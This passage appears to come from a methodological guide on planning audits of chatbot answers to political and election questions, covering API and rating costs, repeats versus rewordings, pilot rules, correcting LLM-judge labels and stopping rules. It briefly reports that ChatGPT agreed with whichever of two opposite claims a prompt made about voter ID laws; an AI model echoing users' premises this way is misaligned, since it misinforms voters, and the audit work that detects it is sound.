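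Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can cost much more because they reread their earlier work at each step. An agent that takes 100 steps and rereads an average of 50,000 tokens each time processes 5 million input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard input price, that costs $40 per run, or $600,000 for 15,000 runs. Rereading stored text costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which would reduce the cost to about $1 per run, plus the cost of storing the text and writing the output. Luettgau and colleagues noted that some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each. A program can often check the result without a human rater. Auditors of agents therefore have good reason to save on runs.

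If each answer also uses 10,000 tokens of web search results, the 15,000 answers cost another $1,200 at the expensive rate, plus any fee per search.

Calls also account for most of the cost when software does all the labelling. In the largest example, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The calls and searches cost $44,782, of which OpenAI and Google covered $11,300 with research credits. That is only about 0.3 cents per response, but to keep the total down, the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens, asked some questions only weekly and limited the number of prompt variations.

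### Chat interfaces and model updates

An auditor who tests the product that ordinary users see faces a different constraint, the time it takes to submit questions. Wang and colleagues, who compared API and chat scores, could send only 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, sending the 2,500 questions for each model in the example would take about 50 hours. Typing the questions by hand, at two minutes per question, would take 500 hours for all six models.

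Cen and colleagues left chat interfaces out of their study because the platforms had strict limits and past conversations could influence new answers, so the team would have needed new accounts every day. Audits that do use chat interfaces tend to be small. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an audit of ChatGPT and Google's AI that collected 497 responses in its first round and 402 in its second. One of its accounts had a history of browsing election-sceptic material, so it could test the effect of browsing history, which an API audit cannot do.

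The auditor also has to pay for rating again whenever a provider replaces a model. Prices for calls fall quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after introducing it, and GPT-6 Luna now costs less than half the reduced price. The time a person needs to read an answer does not fall in the same way. The auditor can reuse the questions and often the answer key, but rating 15,000 new answers takes another 750 hours.

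Auditors can track updates with less rating time by asking each new version the 50 original questions once. For six models, this produces 300 answers, which take 15 hours to rate. If 15% of a model's answers change, the standard error of the change in its average is about 5.5 points. The check can therefore detect a large change that calls for a full audit, but it will miss small ones.

### What audits of different sizes can support

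Four recent audits of political and news answers differ enormously in size, and also in who or what labelled the answers.

| Audit | Questions | Answers per model | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, June 2026 | More than two dozen | More than 120 | A reporter, with a language model for the repeats |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June 2026 | 200, in two languages | 400 | Seven analysts for three-quarters, a language model for the rest |
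| Forum AI, 2026 | 3,136 | About 3,136 | Language models calibrated to experts |
| Cen and colleagues, 2024 election | 573, in 22 versions each | More than a million on average | Software |

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) scored answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, whereas Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. If there were 30 questions, the 95% interval would be about 63% to 90% for OpenAI's share and would reach at most about 26% for Gemini's share of one-sided answers. Thirty questions would therefore be enough to show a difference this large, but too few to establish whether OpenAI's model was more one-sided than DeepSeek's, which was close behind.

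Schaul also asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable. But every prompt, including the repeats, included an instruction to use no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present two sides. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Asking the same questions once more with a longer limit would have added only about 30 answers per model.

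**The Institute for Strategic Dialogue.** de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested how well six models answer voters' questions in ten US states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and 5 misleading ones, and asked each once in English and once in Spanish:

20 questions × 10 states × 2 languages × 6 models = 2,400 answers.

On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Even if the 900 answers in each language carried only as much information as 150 independent answers, the interval for this 16-point gap would run from about 5 to 27 points. All six models did worse in Spanish, so the direction of the gap looks reliable.

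The ranking of the top two models is much less certain. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, each on 150 questions. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +13 points. de la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and describe differences between models as "indicative rather than exact". They had to enter Meta's 400 prompts by hand in its chat interface, so Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others. They also chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the error rates do not describe the whole country.

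Analysts coded 1,800 answers by hand, which would take 90 hours at three minutes each. A language model coded the 600 answers to misleading questions, and analysts checked 30 (5%) of those. Even if the model coded all 30 correctly, its overall accuracy on such answers could still be 89%.

Forum AI asked each chatbot 3,136 questions, which makes sampling error small, but a larger sample does not reduce labelling errors. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with experts 86% of the time. The judges found a factual error in about 30% of all answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

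A single agreement figure is not enough to correct these results. If the judges mislabelled 14% of correct answers and 14% of faulty ones, a true error rate of 22% would appear as 30%. But no model's measured error rate could then fall below 14%, and ChatGPT's did, so the judges' mistakes must follow some other pattern. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is probably too large for labelling errors to explain, unless the judges treat the two styles very differently. Sampling error alone could explain the two-point gap between Claude and Grok.

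A large total does not strengthen individual examples either. Forum AI reports that ChatGPT's answers on voter ID laws agreed with whichever of two opposite claims the prompt made. This is one pair of prompts, and showing a general tendency would take many more.

Rating the 16 million responses in the 2024 election study at three minutes each would take 800,000 hours, so Cen and colleagues compared the responses by their embeddings. They found gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some of which matched announced updates. Daily data collection is well suited to detecting such changes. But more days of data do not add questions, and many of the 573 questions came from templates, such as one that inserted 27 descriptions of a candidate. The 22 versions mostly added text such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", so the study measures sensitivity to who is asking and to instructions more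 than to rewording.

### Running a pilot first

The best way to divide a budget depends on which source of variation is largest, and a small pilot can estimate this. A pilot that asks two models 20 questions, each in two wordings and three times per wording, produces 240 answers and requires 12 hours of rating.

Żatuchin's *Dice Roll* protocol, revised in September 2026, shows why no fixed number of repeats suits every audit. For averages that have to distinguish between questions, the protocol uses the rule

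repeats needed = 4 × variance between repeats / variance between questions.

The 4 in the rule comes from aiming for a reliability of 0.80, which requires the real variance to be four times the noise variance left after averaging. Across 250 different questions about brands, the noise variance was 0.080 and the real variance was 0.414, so the rule gives 0.8 and one answer per question is enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the rule gives 56 repeats, but the data are compatible with any number from 19 up, and with no finite number being enough.

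The number of repeats needed also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In Żatuchin's simulations of two conditions for a single prompt, five repeats of each condition detected a large difference only 15–23% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% took 15 to 25 repeats.

Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the protocol through the company Rankfor.AI, and all five reanalysed data sets come from the same research group. Żatuchin withdrew some results because of synthetic data, including the first version's fixed numbers of repeats, which were supposed to give a reliability of 0.58 for five, 0.74 for ten and 0.81 for fifteen. The pilot rule has better support. Its predictions held in 37 of 39 cases in a preregistered test on three independent collections of answers.

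Once the pilot has supplied the variances, the auditor can weigh them against the cost of writing questions. Suppose a question and its answer key take 30 minutes to write, and one answer from each of six models takes 18 minutes to rate. If every answer to a question uses a different wording, the most efficient number of answers from each model is

√[(30 / 18) × (variance from wording and repeats / variance between questions)].

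With the variances from the previous section's example (0.10 between questions, 0.03 between wordings and 0.09 between repeats), this is √(1.67 × 1.2), or 1.4. The table shows what 200 hours of writing and rating would achieve.

| Answers per question from each model | Questions | Standard error of a model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 181 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.5 points |
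| 10 | 57 | 4.4 points |

One or two answers per question give the same precision, so the auditor can ask every question in two wordings. If each second wording takes five minutes to write and check, the standard error rises only to 3.1 points. The original plan, with 50 questions, 5 wordings and 10 repeats, would take 775 hours and give a standard error of 4.6 points. Cutting the repeats from ten to one would save 675 hours and raise the standard error only to 5.0 points.

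### Rewording a sample of the questions

If good rewordings are slow to write, the auditor can ask 250 questions once and reword a random 50. Rating one answer from each of six models to the 50 reworded questions takes 15 hours, and rating a repeat of the original wording, for the noise baseline, takes another 15. Rating both sets for all 250 questions would take 150 hours. Using 50 questions instead of 250 makes the interval for the average effect of rewording about 2.2 times as wide. The auditor should draw the 50 questions before seeing any answers, or the choice may favour questions that look stable or unstable.

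Another approach is to try many wordings but ask only a few questions in each. PromptEval, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates a difficulty for every question and an effect for every wording at the same time. In a simple version,

log-odds of a correct answer = effect of the wording − difficulty of the question.

If a model gets a question right half the time on average, the log-odds are 0. A wording with an effect of +0.4 would raise the predicted share of correct answers to 60%. If the sample pairs a wording with mostly hard questions, the difficulty term corrects for this. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with about as many answers as it would normally take to evaluate two.

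Auditors can't expect the same saving on a small audit. MMLU has thousands of questions, but with 50 questions, a budget of two answers per question gives only 100 answers, or one for each of the 100 templates. The simple version of the method also assumes that a wording makes every question easier or harder to the same degree. It needs wordings that many questions share, so it can't be used if the auditor rewords each question individually.

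ReliableEval, from Lior and colleagues (2025), addresses how many wordings an auditor needs. It treats the wordings as random draws from all those that keep the meaning, and uses the mean and variance of the scores to work out how many draws are enough. Roughly,

wordings needed = (1.96 × standard deviation between wordings / margin)².

If scores typically differ by 3 points between wordings, an average accurate to within 1 point requires about 35 wordings, and one accurate to within 2 points requires about 9. Asking 50 questions in 9 wordings each produces 450 answers per model, which take 22.5 hours to rate. This margin covers only the uncertainty from wording, and the uncertainty from using only 50 questions is much larger.

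### Correcting a language model's labels

The largest saving would come from having an LLM judge label every answer and people rate only a sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to correct the judge:

corrected share = judge's share in all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample.

Suppose a judge labels 30% of the 15,000 answers problematic, and people rate a random 300 of them. The judge labels 24 answers problematic that the human rater does not, and the reverse happens for 9. The correction is (9 − 24) / 300, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 25%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Human ratings alone would need about 520 answers for the same precision, so using the judge saves 11 of the 26 hours people would spend rating.

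The saving depends on how often the judge is wrong. As a rule of thumb, the judge saves something only if it disagrees with people on a smaller share of answers than p(1 − p), where p is the share being estimated. If half the answers are problematic, the threshold is 25%, and a judge that disagrees on 14% helps considerably. If only 9% are problematic, the threshold is about 8%, and the same judge saves nothing.

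A correction based on all six models together also applies only to the overall share. If the judge is harsher on one model's style, a comparison between models needs a human-rated sample from each. Rating 300 answers from each of the six models takes 90 hours.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested a related correction on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They used human-checked answers to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers (s) and wrong answers (α). If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

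(q − α) / (s − α).

Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs on each benchmark. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it as a judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right nearly as often.

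These results do not rule out prediction-powered inference. With a judge that is wrong on 16% of GPT-5.5's answers, an audit using that method would need at most about 2% more human labels than an audit with no judge. The correction that Choi and colleagues tested performs worse because it divides by s − α, which magnifies every error when a judge accepts many wrong answers. The results for both methods suggest that auditors should measure a judge's errors in a pilot before relying on it.

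The judge's calls also cost money. For the six favourable pairs, using the judge became cheaper than direct checking once a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. At $1.25 per label, it would save money in four of them. The study does not count the extra checking needed to find enough wrong answers. It also covers only questions with an answer key, so the savings for open answers may differ.

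Choi and colleagues also improved human checking without a judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. The method works even if the stated confidence is too high, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones. But asking for confidence changes the prompt in a chatbot audit, so grouping the answers by topic may be safer.

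### Deciding in advance when to stop

An auditor can also save money by collecting answers in batches and stopping early, but stopping as soon as the result looks interesting raises the risk of a false finding. If two chatbots are equally good and the auditor tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding a false difference at least once is about 14%. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% for each test brings the overall risk back to 5%.

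It is often simpler to stop when the estimate is precise enough. For example, the auditor could decide to ask at least 100 and at most 400 questions, and to stop once the 95% interval is no wider than ±5 points. With one answer per question, a chatbot that gives problematic answers a third of the time would need about 340 questions. One that does so 10% of the time would need about 140, which is 200 fewer than a fixed plan would have included. This rule depends on the interval's width, not on which chatbot is ahead, so the auditor has little opportunity to stop at a convenient result.

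The questions should be in random order, since a batch that covers only vaccines is weak evidence about the rest of the audit. A rewording check needs its own minimum number of questions, because ten questions without a flip prove very little, even though they may look like a good reason to stop. The auditor can easily write down the minimum, the maximum and the stopping rule before the first call, and publishing them lets readers check that the auditor followed them.
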